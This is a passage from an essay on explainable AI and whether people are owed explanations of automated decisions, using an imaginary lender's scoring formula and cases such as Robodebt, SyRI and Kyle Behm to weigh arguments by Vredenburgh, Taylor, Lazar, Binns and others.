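Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, finds conditions under which a model's decision stays the same in nearly all similar cases. For the imaginary lender's original formula, one anchor would be an income below 45,000, debts of at least 10,000 and a postcode risk of at least 2, because anyone who meets all three scores below 4. The applicant might object that nobody with an income above 35,000 and debts below 15,000 should be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if enough similar people meet both sets of conditions, such a conflict shows that the model decides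 at least one similar case wrongly.

Their argument is less convincing here. Their counterexample for Anchors is about a person the objection doesn't cover. It does cover this applicant, so if the objection is sound, the refusal is wrong. But the applicant didn't need the anchor to work that out, because they already knew their income, their debts and that the lender had refused them.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) makes a different objection to LIME and Shapley values, arguing that someone who challenges them is only challenging an approximation of the model. Leonelli would build systems around a Bayesian network, a map of how facts affect one another's probabilities, which experts write before the system makes any decisions. A person could then dispute a particular step, such as how the system assessed their employment status. But more accurate approximations wouldn't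 answer Freiesleben and colleagues' objection, because LIME matches the model perfectly in their example.

Huang and Grote would probably still let the German borrower contest the decision. For that, they require only evidence strong enough to make a lender review a decision, not evidence strong enough to reverse it. A model that rewards people for asking for 38 more is surely worth reviewing. So ordinary explanations can help people contest decisions, as long as someone at the lender is willing to investigate.

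### Evidence about the applicant's own case

To get a refusal reversed, the applicant needs better evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds.

The simplest reason to challenge a decision is wrong data. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's debt as 10,000, but the applicant owes only 5,000. The correct score is 8 − 1.5 − 2 = 4.5, so the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant won't discover the mistake from a letter that says only that an income of 45,000 would have been enough. But if the letter says that a debt of 6,660 would have been enough, they will notice that they already owe less.

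Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors, since nobody knows in advance which figure is wrong. Showing people the data is much easier. Freiesleben and colleagues agree, and would also let the applicant enter the correct figures and see whether the result changes. If the lender objected that its model might also be wrong when given the corrected figures, it would have to explain why it uses the model.

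The lender can also improve the letter. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest wording that tells people what would have changed the result. People who already meet those conditions could appeal, and others would have until a certain date to meet them.

Conflicting models provide another kind of evidence. Developers make many choices that have little to do with lending, such as the random numbers that start the training process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. At least 40% of the models the lender might have used would then misjudge this person, because 60 are wrong if the applicant should get the loan and 40 are wrong if not.

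In general, the chance that a randomly chosen model gets the case wrong is at least

min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes the lender has the right data. The lender must also pick the models at random and without looking at the applicant's case, or it could pick ones that agree.

Freiesleben and colleagues think this sort of disagreement can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a 60–40 split. The 40% describes the whole group of models, not the chance that this refusal is wrong, and a lender that took a majority vote would still refuse. But the split does show that the result depended heavily on which model the lender happened to use, and the applicant can't learn that from an explanation of that model alone. The split is a good reason for a person to review the case.

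Finally, a loan applicant may have important information that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce old drafts and handwritten notes. They argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that ideal predictions based on more information lead to the same number of normatively incorrect decisions or fewer.

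The proof works only if the lender treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment has 200 applicants who each seem to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 fail to repay. If the lender then learns that 100 of them have a 95% chance and the rest have a 75% chance, it refuses the second group. It now makes only 5 bad loans but turns away 75 people who would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 30 to 80. The lender is still better off, because an 80% requirement makes sense only if a bad loan costs it four times as much as a lost customer.

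Applicants don't always benefit when lenders know more about them. The right to submit new facts after a refusal, such as a job contract, is safer because the applicant decides what to reveal and has already been turned down. But the lender has no model that includes the contract, so an employee has to judge how much it matters, and a confident applicant may get a better hearing than a shy one with equally good evidence.

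### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote consider more kinds of error than Freiesleben and colleagues do, including discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who did badly on employers' personality tests. The most useful counterfactual for Behm would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness had affected the result but didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim about his work.

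Huang and Grote also give the example of Kenji, an applicant whom a company would have hired if he had one more year of experience. It would also have hired him if he were white. A search for the smallest change might find only the first counterfactual, but Huang and Grote argue that the second should be enough for him to demand a review. A single counterfactual is unlikely to both offer recourse and reveal discrimination, because recourse requires something the person can change, while discrimination usually involves something they can't.

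Checking for every kind of discrimination also takes many tests. A company might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, there are three combinations to test for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

A model may also be reliable in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If he knew enough medicine, he could use the counterfactual about his diet to argue that this reason doesn't apply to him. The prediction might still be right, though, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

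Since no lender or hospital can guess which counterfactual each person needs, Huang and Grote would let people query the model themselves a limited number of times. The refused applicant might enter their true debt in one query and a different postcode in another, and would be approved both times. This takes far fewer attempts than comparing applicants who happen to differ, which took Le Merrer and Trédan more than a hundred. It also makes it harder for a lender to give only the explanation that suits it. Applicants would still have to trust the results, though, because a lender could run the queries on an altered copy of its model that ignores postcodes.

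The limit on questions protects the lender's secrets and other people's privacy, because outsiders can sometimes use a model's answers to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. If the imaginary lender gave exact scores, three questions would be enough to work out the weights for income, debt and postcode. If it answered only "approved" or "refused", the applicant would learn much less from each question, and would need five to narrow the income required from a range of 32,000 to a range of 1,000. Real models have many more inputs and are harder to copy, but Barocas and colleagues still doubt that companies will let people explore them freely.

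Because people can ask so few questions, they have to choose well, and Huang and Grote admit that many won't know what to ask. Behm might not have realised that his illness was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of the inputs that matter most on average, and providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. A case worker could have asked Behm about his medical history, as a doctor asks a patient with a headache about recent changes in their life.

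Huang and Grote assume that a machine makes the whole decision. If a loan officer has the final say, the questions cover only part of what happened. The officer may have corrected the model's mistake or added a new one, so the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score.

### Who pays and who does the work

Case workers, extra models and staff to read new evidence all cost money, which the lender may recover by charging borrowers more. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest a decision means little without the information to use it, and that an organisation that can't provide that information should perhaps not automate the decision. That seems reasonable for a mortgage. But a full review of a very small loan could cost more than the loan is worth to either side, so it would make more sense to show people their data and correct any errors.

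Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also worry that burdensome advice encourages people to blame themselves. Someone who can't earn another 5,000 may conclude that the refusal is their own fault. They suggest that the lender limit how much effort it will recommend. If a change exceeded that limit, the lender would still describe it but admit that it is probably too hard. The lender could also count how often this happens. If most of the people it refuses in one area have no realistic way to qualify, the problem probably isn't their individual choices.

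The people who most need to contest decisions are often the least able to do so. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer wrongly classes the treatment as "non-routine" and won't pay for it. The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and the bill could bankrupt them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore want relatives or appointed representatives to be able to act on a person's behalf.

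They also consider the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes a single refusal so damaging, and gives poor people yet another task. They answer that society can work on both problems, and that rich people already have recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to deal with a parking ticket or call in a favour to get a job. That is a good reason to give more people recourse, but it doesn't show that explanations will do so. If the lender sends everyone the same letter, people with savings and free time will still be the most likely to use it.

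Nobody yet knows how large this problem is. Barocas and colleagues call for research into what people do after they receive an explanation, and suggest that lenders study how earlier applicants who were refused later won approval. Such studies would help a lender recommend changes that have worked for similar people. They would reveal less about how well people can contest decisions, because people who never suspect an error don't complain.

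A bank can correct some errors before anyone complains. Huang and Grote suggest that it ask people to confirm that its data about them is correct. If the lender did this before each decision, the applicant with a debt of 5,000 would get the loan without contesting anything. But this wouldn't help an applicant whose data is accurate and who objects to losing a point for their postcode.

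## Whether individuals are owed an explanation

A lender might explain its refusals because the law requires it or because it hopes to keep its customers. Philosophers ask whether it also has a moral duty to explain them. If it does, a refused applicant has a claim on the money the lender budgets for explanations, and the lender can't dismiss that claim just because its loan officers would make good use of the same money.

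Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that individuals are owed an explanation. One case behind the argument is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used results from a research company's complex, proprietary model to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

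### The test for a right

Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may choose to do. Because these limits are a burden, a proposed right has to meet three conditions.

- It protects an interest that is morally important, widely shared and under threat.
- It is necessary, in the sense that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, so that nobody could reasonably reject it, including the people who have to provide what it requires.

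Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, and to pursue those things under an institution's rules. A borrower has this ability if they can influence the lender's rules, plan their finances to meet them, and get mistakes or unfair treatment corrected.

Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid, in which a few people make the rules and knowledge of them is scattered among the staff. These can include private companies that control something people need for a reasonable plan of life, as lenders often do. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he never learns the rules of the court that condemns him, so he could not have obeyed them or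 used them to defend himself.

The main critics tend not to dispute that this interest matters. They ask whether explanations are the best way to protect it, whether anyone can provide them, and what drawbacks they would have.

### What the lender would have to say

Vredenburgh bases the content of the right on what people would need to know. To influence or challenge a rule, they need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. She calls an explanation that provides this a rule-based normative explanation. In her example, the US communications regulator asked for public comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. Someone asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally might not have understood the question, let alone known what to consider. US agencies therefore publish their reasons along with their proposals.

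To plan ahead, people need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rules with general facts about what produces the result the institution wants. For a lender, those are facts about what helps borrowers in general repay. This differs from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues propose, which concern how the model processed one application.

The imaginary lender could meet both requirements on one page. It would say that it adds points for income, subtracts points for debt and for the risk it assigns to the applicant's area, and approves anyone with 4 or more. It would also explain why it thinks each of these matters and what tends to make people better at repaying. An applicant whose data is accurate would then know that their postcode counted against them and could dispute the lender's reason, which they couldn't do with the letter that mentioned only an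 income of 45,000. General facts about repayment are also harder to game, since they encourage people to become safer borrowers rather than to move a debt to a relative for a month.

Vredenburgh argues that knowing a system's general rules can help someone who thinks their own case went wrong. Her example is an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid benefits, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would calculate an income of 1,000 for every fortnight and wrongly flag the picker as overpaid during the months without work. The government would then demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

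That worked because the mistake was in the rule. A wrong debt figure in one applicant's file wouldn't show up in any description of the rules, so applicants would need to see their own data as well.

### Why a clue is not enough

Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, never received an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This looks like a problem for the condition of necessity, because an easily obtained piece of evidence was enough to file the complaint without an explanation.

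Vredenburgh thinks that most people in Kyle's position whose fathers weren't lawyers would never have complained, because people without expertise often can't tell when a particular fact is being used wrongly. Some employers, for instance, treat applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, though it is doubtful that they are a good one. An applicant who learns only that their credit score counted against them probably won't know that the employer was using it to judge trustworthiness, so they can't challenge that use.

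The example also suggests that an explanation alone may not be enough, since Kyle might still have done nothing if he'd had a full explanation but no lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh therefore adds a right to free experts and advocates. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, people received "failure to cooperate" notices. Before the pilot, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. A caseworker who hears from many people can also notice patterns that no single applicant could see, such as a hundred people with the same illness all scoring "red".

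This may make the expert more valuable than the explanation. *Beyond transparency*, which examines governments' use of algorithms, argues that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. Dependence on an adviser would be especially worrying if the lender paid the adviser, because the lender would again influence which reasons the applicant hears. An applicant who can choose an independent adviser still depends on one, but in the way most people depend on doctors and lawyers.

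### Whether the cost is tolerable

There may be no explanation that is both useful and affordable. A simple one may leave out what matters, most applicants can't use a detailed one, and writing a different one for everybody would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes combining general rules with free help from experts. She points out that many legal systems already make organisations give reasons, which suggests that the cost is bearable. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, employers should set clear rules and record why they acted.

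For models too complex to describe directly, Vredenburgh relies on software that builds a simpler model and checks how often the two give the same result. This is probably the weakest part of her argument, because the bail experiment showed that a simplified model can match nearly all of the original's predictions and still hide its use of race and gender. She recognises the danger that a simplified model will only make people feel that they understand.

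If no accurate description of a procedure exists, she thinks the stakes determine whether an institution may use it. When a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the institution may not use a procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply. When it hands out benefits, vaguer explanations can be enough, provided they leave everyone about equally well placed to compete. She treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender that couldn't describe its formula might have to replace it. Applicants would also have less need of a personal explanation if the government made banks use several different scoring models, because a refusal under one of them would do less damage.

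### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that there are good reasons to want explanations but doubts that they establish a right to them. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long-term loan history. The bank might count loan history because it shows how responsibly people handle credit, or only because richer people tend to have more of it. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. So to judge the refusal, the applicant needs to know both that loan history affected the decision and why.

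Taylor sees three obstacles to giving individuals an explanation. In a complex model, it may be impossible to reliably identify which factors made a difference to a decision. The model also has no reasons for its decisions, so it can't justify them. And giving people everything they need from an explanation would require companies to disclose far more than bank managers or actuaries ever had to.

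Vredenburgh's right is a claim against the institution, whereas the comparison with the cloud shows only that it is a mistake to ask the model for an explanation. Somebody at the bank decided to count loan history, or to use software that would count whatever predicts repayment. Taylor considers that a system might reflect its owner's reasons, and replies that companies usually keep those secret as well. But a right to explanation is meant to end that secrecy, so the secrecy can't show that the right is impossible. Sometimes the bank's honest answer would be that loan history improved its predictions and nobody had asked why. The applicant would learn something important, and could reasonably object to that answer.

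Complexity is a more serious obstacle, and Taylor describes it as an open empirical question. If researchers find reliable ways to identify what made a difference, this objection becomes much weaker.

### Judging the results instead

Taylor suggests that people should judge automated decisions mainly by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, whatever anyone intended. When British schools cancelled exams during the pandemic, an algorithm calculated grades partly from each school's expected performance, so students at underperforming schools got lower marks. That pattern gave people good reason to object, even if they knew nothing about the calculation.

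This approach suits the complaint about postcodes. An auditor could compare people with the same income and debts in different areas, and no applicant would have to complain or even understand the formula. It works less well for isolated mistakes. Suppose the lender refuses 2,000 people, 40 of them because of wrong debt records, and the errors are spread evenly across areas and groups, so comparing refusal rates would not expose them. If auditors recheck 500 of the 2,000 files, they can expect to find 10 of the 40. That is enough to estimate how common the problem is, but the other 30 people will still be without a loan unless the lender checks the remaining files. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on results would serve each purpose of explanations, including protecting people's control over their own lives.

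Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that explanations of single decisions or of whole systems are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

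Huang and Grote have a good case that explanations aren't always the best means. Their suggestion of asking everyone to confirm their data before the decision might catch most of the 40 errors without anyone reading an explanation. That is a problem for Vredenburgh, who has to show that explanations work better than the alternatives. But confirming data doesn't help people who want to challenge a rule or plan around it.

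The point about rarity is less convincing. The 40 people don't know that their decisions were wrong, so the lender can reach them only by explaining its decisions to all 2,000. At £5 per explanation, this costs £10,000, or £250 per corrected error if all 40 people notice and complain, and £1,000 if only 10 do. Whether this is too much depends on the size of the loans and how often people spot mistakes, and moral argument can't determine either. Explanations would also help many of the other 1,960 people to plan, however rare the errors are.

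These doubts about a right to an explanation don't support the aim of building users' trust. If only results matter, explanations for loan officers must improve results too, and in the pooled experiments they added very little beyond what the recommendation achieved alone. A lender persuaded by Taylor or by Karlan and Kugelberg might reasonably spend money on audits and accurate records before buying explanations for anyone.

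### One standard for people and machines

A bank manager might never have had to justify refusing a loan on a hunch, so it can seem unfair to demand more from a formula that makes fewer mistakes. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly complain that defenders of a right to explanation demand extra justification for some automated decisions but not for comparable public policies based on social or natural science. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, argue instead that automated systems should be more transparent than people.

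Vredenburgh largely avoids this dispute because her right covers any institution of the relevant kind, so the manager with a hunch would violate it too. She does say that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because software can easily explain an algorithm. Software can produce explanations easily, but accurate ones are harder to get, as with the credit model whose "important" features changed from one run to the next.

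A single standard can still lead to different procedures for a manager and a formula. An applicant could ask the manager a follow-up question, or try a manager at another branch who might decide differently. A formula used in every branch repeats its mistakes in all of them, so a published account of its rules is useful to many more people. If an officer can overrule the formula, the same standard applies to the officer, and the applicant would need to know what each contributed to the decision.

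### What giving reasons does to the person who gives them

Judges and officials gave reasons for their decisions long before anyone used machine learning. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask what this practice achieves and whether explanations of AI could do the same for "end users", a term that in their argument includes the people subject to a system's decisions. They identify four functions of giving reasons in law:

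- to produce better and more just decisions
- to allow due process, including the chance to challenge a decision
- to respect the agency of the people involved
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority

The first function depends on a human decision-maker. Someone who must write down their reasons tends to think more carefully, and may change their mind when the reasons look poor on paper. An explanation that software generates after a model's decision has no such effect on the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that these explanations fail at the first three functions but are very good at the fourth, so they may make people accept decisions without making the decisions better. The researchers worry especially about manipulation, given what language models can now write, and suggest that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

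This is a strong argument against automatic refusal letters. It fits the experiment in which participants preferred the navigation assistants that were best at persuading them to take slower routes. But it is weaker against Vredenburgh's proposal, because people at the lender would have to write down the reasons for its rules. A manager who had to defend the postcode term to customers might decide to drop it. Researchers could test this by comparing lenders' rules before and after they had to publish their reasons.

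### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise a different objection to basing the right on self-advocacy. They say an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it, to be useful for self-advocacy. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria rather than set them beforehand.

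Cordasco and Véliz argue that AI systems face a trade-off between giving reasons that outsiders can check and making good decisions. A research institute hiring a scientist faces a similar trade-off. Its panel might recognise an unusual candidate's promise without having known in advance what it was looking for. If the panel had to give reasons that an outsider could check, it would be safer to count publications, but it might end up with a worse scientist.

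They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to what they call thick explanation, because such a right would systematically make decisions worse. When institutions do owe people a thick explanation, it is on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. That leaves room for arguments like Kim and Routledge's, which start from customers' trust in a company.

The objection seems to apply less to lending than to hiring scientists. A lender knows from the start that it wants borrowers who will repay, even if it has to discover which facts predict repayment. The general rules Vredenburgh asks for may also be less detailed than the explanations Cordasco and Véliz have in mind.

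It also matters whether accuracy is measured before or after applicants challenge their refusals. Suppose an opaque formula wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants, and a simpler one that the lender can explain wrongly refuses 50. If nobody can effectively challenge the opaque formula, all 40 refusals stand. If explanations help 15 of the 50 get their refusals reversed, only 35 stand, and the simpler formula does less harm despite being less accurate at first. It does more harm if fewer than 10 of the 50 succeed, and no experiment described so far shows whether real applicants would reach that number.

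*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) would change the AI's role instead of the formula. It recommends against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It would still allow opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions, as long as people can explain the decisions themselves. For example, a lender could use an opaque model to flag documents that look forged, and have an officer decide about the loan on grounds the officer can state. The applicant could then still get an explanation, but if a model predicts repayment better than officers do, handing the decision back to them could lead to more wrongful refusals as well as more bad loans.

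### What the lender owes before it decides

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque algorithms threaten people's autonomy when institutions use them to make life-changing decisions. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Some of these duties concern evidence. The paper discusses evidence that it is morally wrong to use, and decision-makers who ignore evidence that is available to them.

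On this view, a lender might wrong an applicant by ignoring their signed contract for a better job, or by counting a fact it shouldn't have. The applicant would be wronged even if they never asked for an explanation, and a clear letter afterwards wouldn't undo the wrong. Officers also need to know what the formula took into account, because otherwise they can't make sure that the lender has met its duty to consider the applicant properly.

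In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion by asking who is responsible. They argue that someone often has to be directly responsible for a decision made with AI, and that this person can't be responsible without having an explanation of the system's recommendation available, ideally one that gives reasons. The lender would then have to give its officers explanations for the applicants' sake, even if the officers already justifiably trusted the formula. A good test record can justify that trust, but it doesn't help an officer explain to an applicant why their postcode lowered their score by a point.

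## How explanations serve public control of a system

A loan officer who tells an applicant that their postcode lowered their score has explained one refusal. But the postcode rule also affects people who never apply for a loan, such as shopkeepers who lose business when local people can't borrow. If explanations are meant to serve society, everyone the rule affects should be able to find out how the lender's system works and, if they have good reason to object, get it changed or withdrawn.

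To control a system, the public needs to know why it exists, what it is meant to achieve, which data it uses, how often it makes mistakes, and who suffers from them. Many people will rely on others to examine this information. Dhar and colleagues include auditors and advocacy groups among those who check systems. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adds courts, accident investigators and insurers. Journalists do similar work.

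### What an account of one decision leaves out

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom a company rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. From most explanation methods, Nora would learn which facts about her counted, such as how long she stayed in earlier jobs. She would not learn why the company's developers chose a particular set of past applicants to train the algorithm, chose those facts to describe people, or told it to look for people unlikely to quit. A different choice at any of these points might have got Nora the job, so Kasirzadeh treats these choices as part of the explanation for her rejection.

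Suppose the algorithm represents each applicant by age, education, gender and time in their last job. Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, and most people in her society think this should count in her favour. An explanation could describe perfectly how the four facts led to her rejection without revealing that the company had left out something important.

The choice of what to predict can do even more harm. Kasirzadeh describes a study of systems that decide which patients get scarce extra healthcare. When the systems used predicted healthcare costs to measure who would benefit, the results were bad for Black patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but hospitals usually spend 10,000 a year on one and 5,000 on the other, who finds it harder to get appointments. A system that predicts both costs correctly will give the extra care to the first patient. The explanation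 that the second patient's predicted costs were too low would be true, but the problem is that cost is a poor proxy for need.

Kasirzadeh's framework has three parts. "Reasons" are the possible explanations, including explanations of the design. "Values" are the ethical and social judgements behind the design, and "stakeholders" are the people who assess both, including policymakers, philosophers and social scientists as well as users and developers. The case for explaining design choices is convincing, but the framework is less helpful for deciding which to explain first. Kasirzadeh accepts that not everyone needs every explanation. The imaginary lender could start with a page that answers five questions.

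| What the lender explains | Its answer might be | What someone could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system exists | To decide faster and make fewer bad loans | Ask whether it has achieved either |
| What it optimises | Repayment, with no penalty for refusing good customers | Ask the lender to count wrongful refusals too |
| Which data and proxies it uses | Income, debt, and the area's past defaults | Show that the figures for an area are out of date |
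| How often it errs, and for whom | Estimated mistakes in each area | Compare areas, as a journalist might |
| Who made these choices | The manager who approved the postcode rule | Question that manager, in court if necessary |

Software can't supply most of these answers. McDermid and colleagues point out that good reasons for a model's weights have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model.

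### An error that was easier to see in the rule

Robodebt, an Australian system, averaged people's income across fortnights. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, it treated the A$26,000 total as A$1,000 in each of the 26.

The effect depends on the benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that it pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, and that this person claimed it only when they had no work.

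| In each fortnight without work | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the averaging creates a debt of A$5,850, although the person received exactly what they were entitled to.

Now suppose they get a notice that they earned A$26,000 last year and must repay A$5,850. If they check the income figure, they will find it correct. A feature attribution would show that the debt was due to their income, and a counterfactual would show that they would owe nothing if they had earned A$2,600 or less. Both explanations are accurate, but neither reveals that the system treated them as working all year.

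But anyone who learns that the government divides yearly income by 26 can see that this will misstate the fortnightly income of people with irregular work. They can also see that the rule is harmless for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. And they can warn seasonal workers who haven't received a notice yet, so one explanation can help thousands of people.

Lazar (2022) writes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that Robodebt's errors fell disproportionately on the people least able to bear them, and that an explanation of its decisions showed that the system "applied rules it had no business applying". But exposing the rule was not enough to stop its use. Newspapers were reporting the scheme's failures by January 2017, yet the government kept using income averaging until late 2019. It agreed to repay the money only after people had taken it to court.

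Robodebt's rule was also unusually simple. Nobody could summarise a model made of hundreds of decision trees so briefly. But the people who prepare data for such a model make some simple choices, such as whether to use weekly or yearly income, and they can explain each of those in a sentence.

### A court that could not check the system

Outsiders couldn't look for a mistake like this in the Dutch government's SyRI system because the government kept the details secret. SyRI combined records from different public agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and others sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government did not appeal.

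The government had refused to publish SyRI's model or the fraud indicators it used, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court concluded that nobody could adequately verify how the system worked. This mattered partly because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, where it might have discriminated against residents.

The government lost because it had not given the public enough information to justify such a serious intrusion into their lives. The groups won without showing that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person, and the ruling doesn't show that the system's predictions were inaccurate. An approach based only on individual explanations would have missed this case, because people didn't necessarily know that it had flagged them.

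### Reasons that everyone could accept

People who know a rule may still disagree about whether it is a good one. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone who may penalize an inadequate justification. A bank, for example, would have to explain to a refused applicant how its credit scoring works and why it is appropriate. If the applicant rejected this justification, the bank might have to reconsider the decision or face a sanction.

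It is hard to decide whose standards the bank's reasons should meet. If the bank judges them itself, accountability can become a ritual that makes its decisions look legitimate. But if each applicant can reject any reason they dislike, even an accurate and fair system will fail, because somebody will always object, perhaps because they distrust all statistics.

Binns's solution is a form of public justification called public reason, the idea that people should justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that all reasonable people could accept. A government shouldn't force atheists to follow Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope does know God's will. Similarly, an organisation that uses an algorithm should be able to defend it without relying on controversial beliefs.

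Some online lenders have considered how quickly applicants scroll through a website, or whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. Reasonable people disagree about whether a correlation is enough to justify treating someone differently. Under Binns's proposal, a lender would have to defend its use of such facts by widely accepted standards of evidence and fairness, and couldn't just say that the algorithm had found a pattern. If the lender's only explanation was that a neural network produced the result, the public might decide that its justification had failed by default.

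The same standard limits what people can complain about. Binns imagines a tenant-scoring system whose designers remove an old bias in favour of one religious group. Members of that group may now find it harder to rent a home, but they can't reasonably object, because religion was never an acceptable reason to favour them.

The postcode rule is harder to settle this way. The lender might argue that the rule reduces losses and so keeps loans cheap. Residents might reply that nobody should pay for their neighbours' defaults. Both arguments appeal to principles that reasonable people could accept. Public reason would stop the lender from relying on prejudice or refusing to give a reason, but it doesn't determine which argument should win. Binns expects the shared principles to emerge from deliberation between equal citizens and doesn't specify what they are, so in practice somebody still has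 to choose between the two arguments.

### Who has the right to decide

Lazar puts more weight on this last problem. Anyone who has power over others must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. A wise and kind dictator might meet the first requirement but not the third. Lazar argues that in a democracy the governed give others the right to govern, and they can't properly give or withdraw this authority if they don't know how it is being used.

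Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by having a computer choose them at random, notify them in secret, and keep no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up litter. The resident has no way to find out whether this person is a real constable, so it is doubtful that the order gives the resident any reason to obey. The town tried to create an authority but failed because it made the appointments in secret.

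Lazar derives a publicity requirement from such cases, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to work out whether those in power are following proper rules and have the right to govern. A government therefore owes explanations primarily to the political community, but also to the individuals it makes decisions about. Lazar thinks this duty complements the individual right that Vredenburgh defends.

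The public can have reason to object to a decision even when it is correct. Suppose a welfare office uses a secret rule to refuse a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it. That person may have little to complain about, but the public can still object that nobody authorised the rule. Lazar also thinks that giving good reasons for a decision isn't enough, because the office may not have used them to reach it. The public needs to know how the decision was made, especially when there was no good reason for it.

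To meet the requirement, an organisation would have to explain

- which rules and evidence the system uses
- whether it treats similar people alike
- whether a small change in the data, or an equally good model, would have given a different result
- who made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

Lazar says that public control of a system requires good records, but not a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. For instance, when a government hires a company to turn a law into software, the programmers may change the law's meaning without any authority to do so. The public can discover this only if someone can trace the change back to the programmers.

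This argument applies most clearly to governments and to companies powerful enough to set rules for large parts of life. A small lender with many competitors hardly governs anyone, but a company whose credit score most banks use might, because one change to its formula could affect borrowers everywhere. Lazar makes a similar point about the company behind COMPAS, a tool that informs decisions about detaining defendants before trial in many parts of the United States. Lazar argues that if people had no reasonable alternative, such a company can't simply reply that they consented to its terms.

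Even if a secret system could be legitimate, citizens would have no reliable way to notice when it stopped being so. Public control therefore doesn't depend on settling whether legitimacy requires that the public can know how a system works. Some people may doubt that it does, because an election in which officials counted every vote correctly would seem fair even if a fire destroyed the ballots before anyone could check them.

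### Before there is a decision to explain

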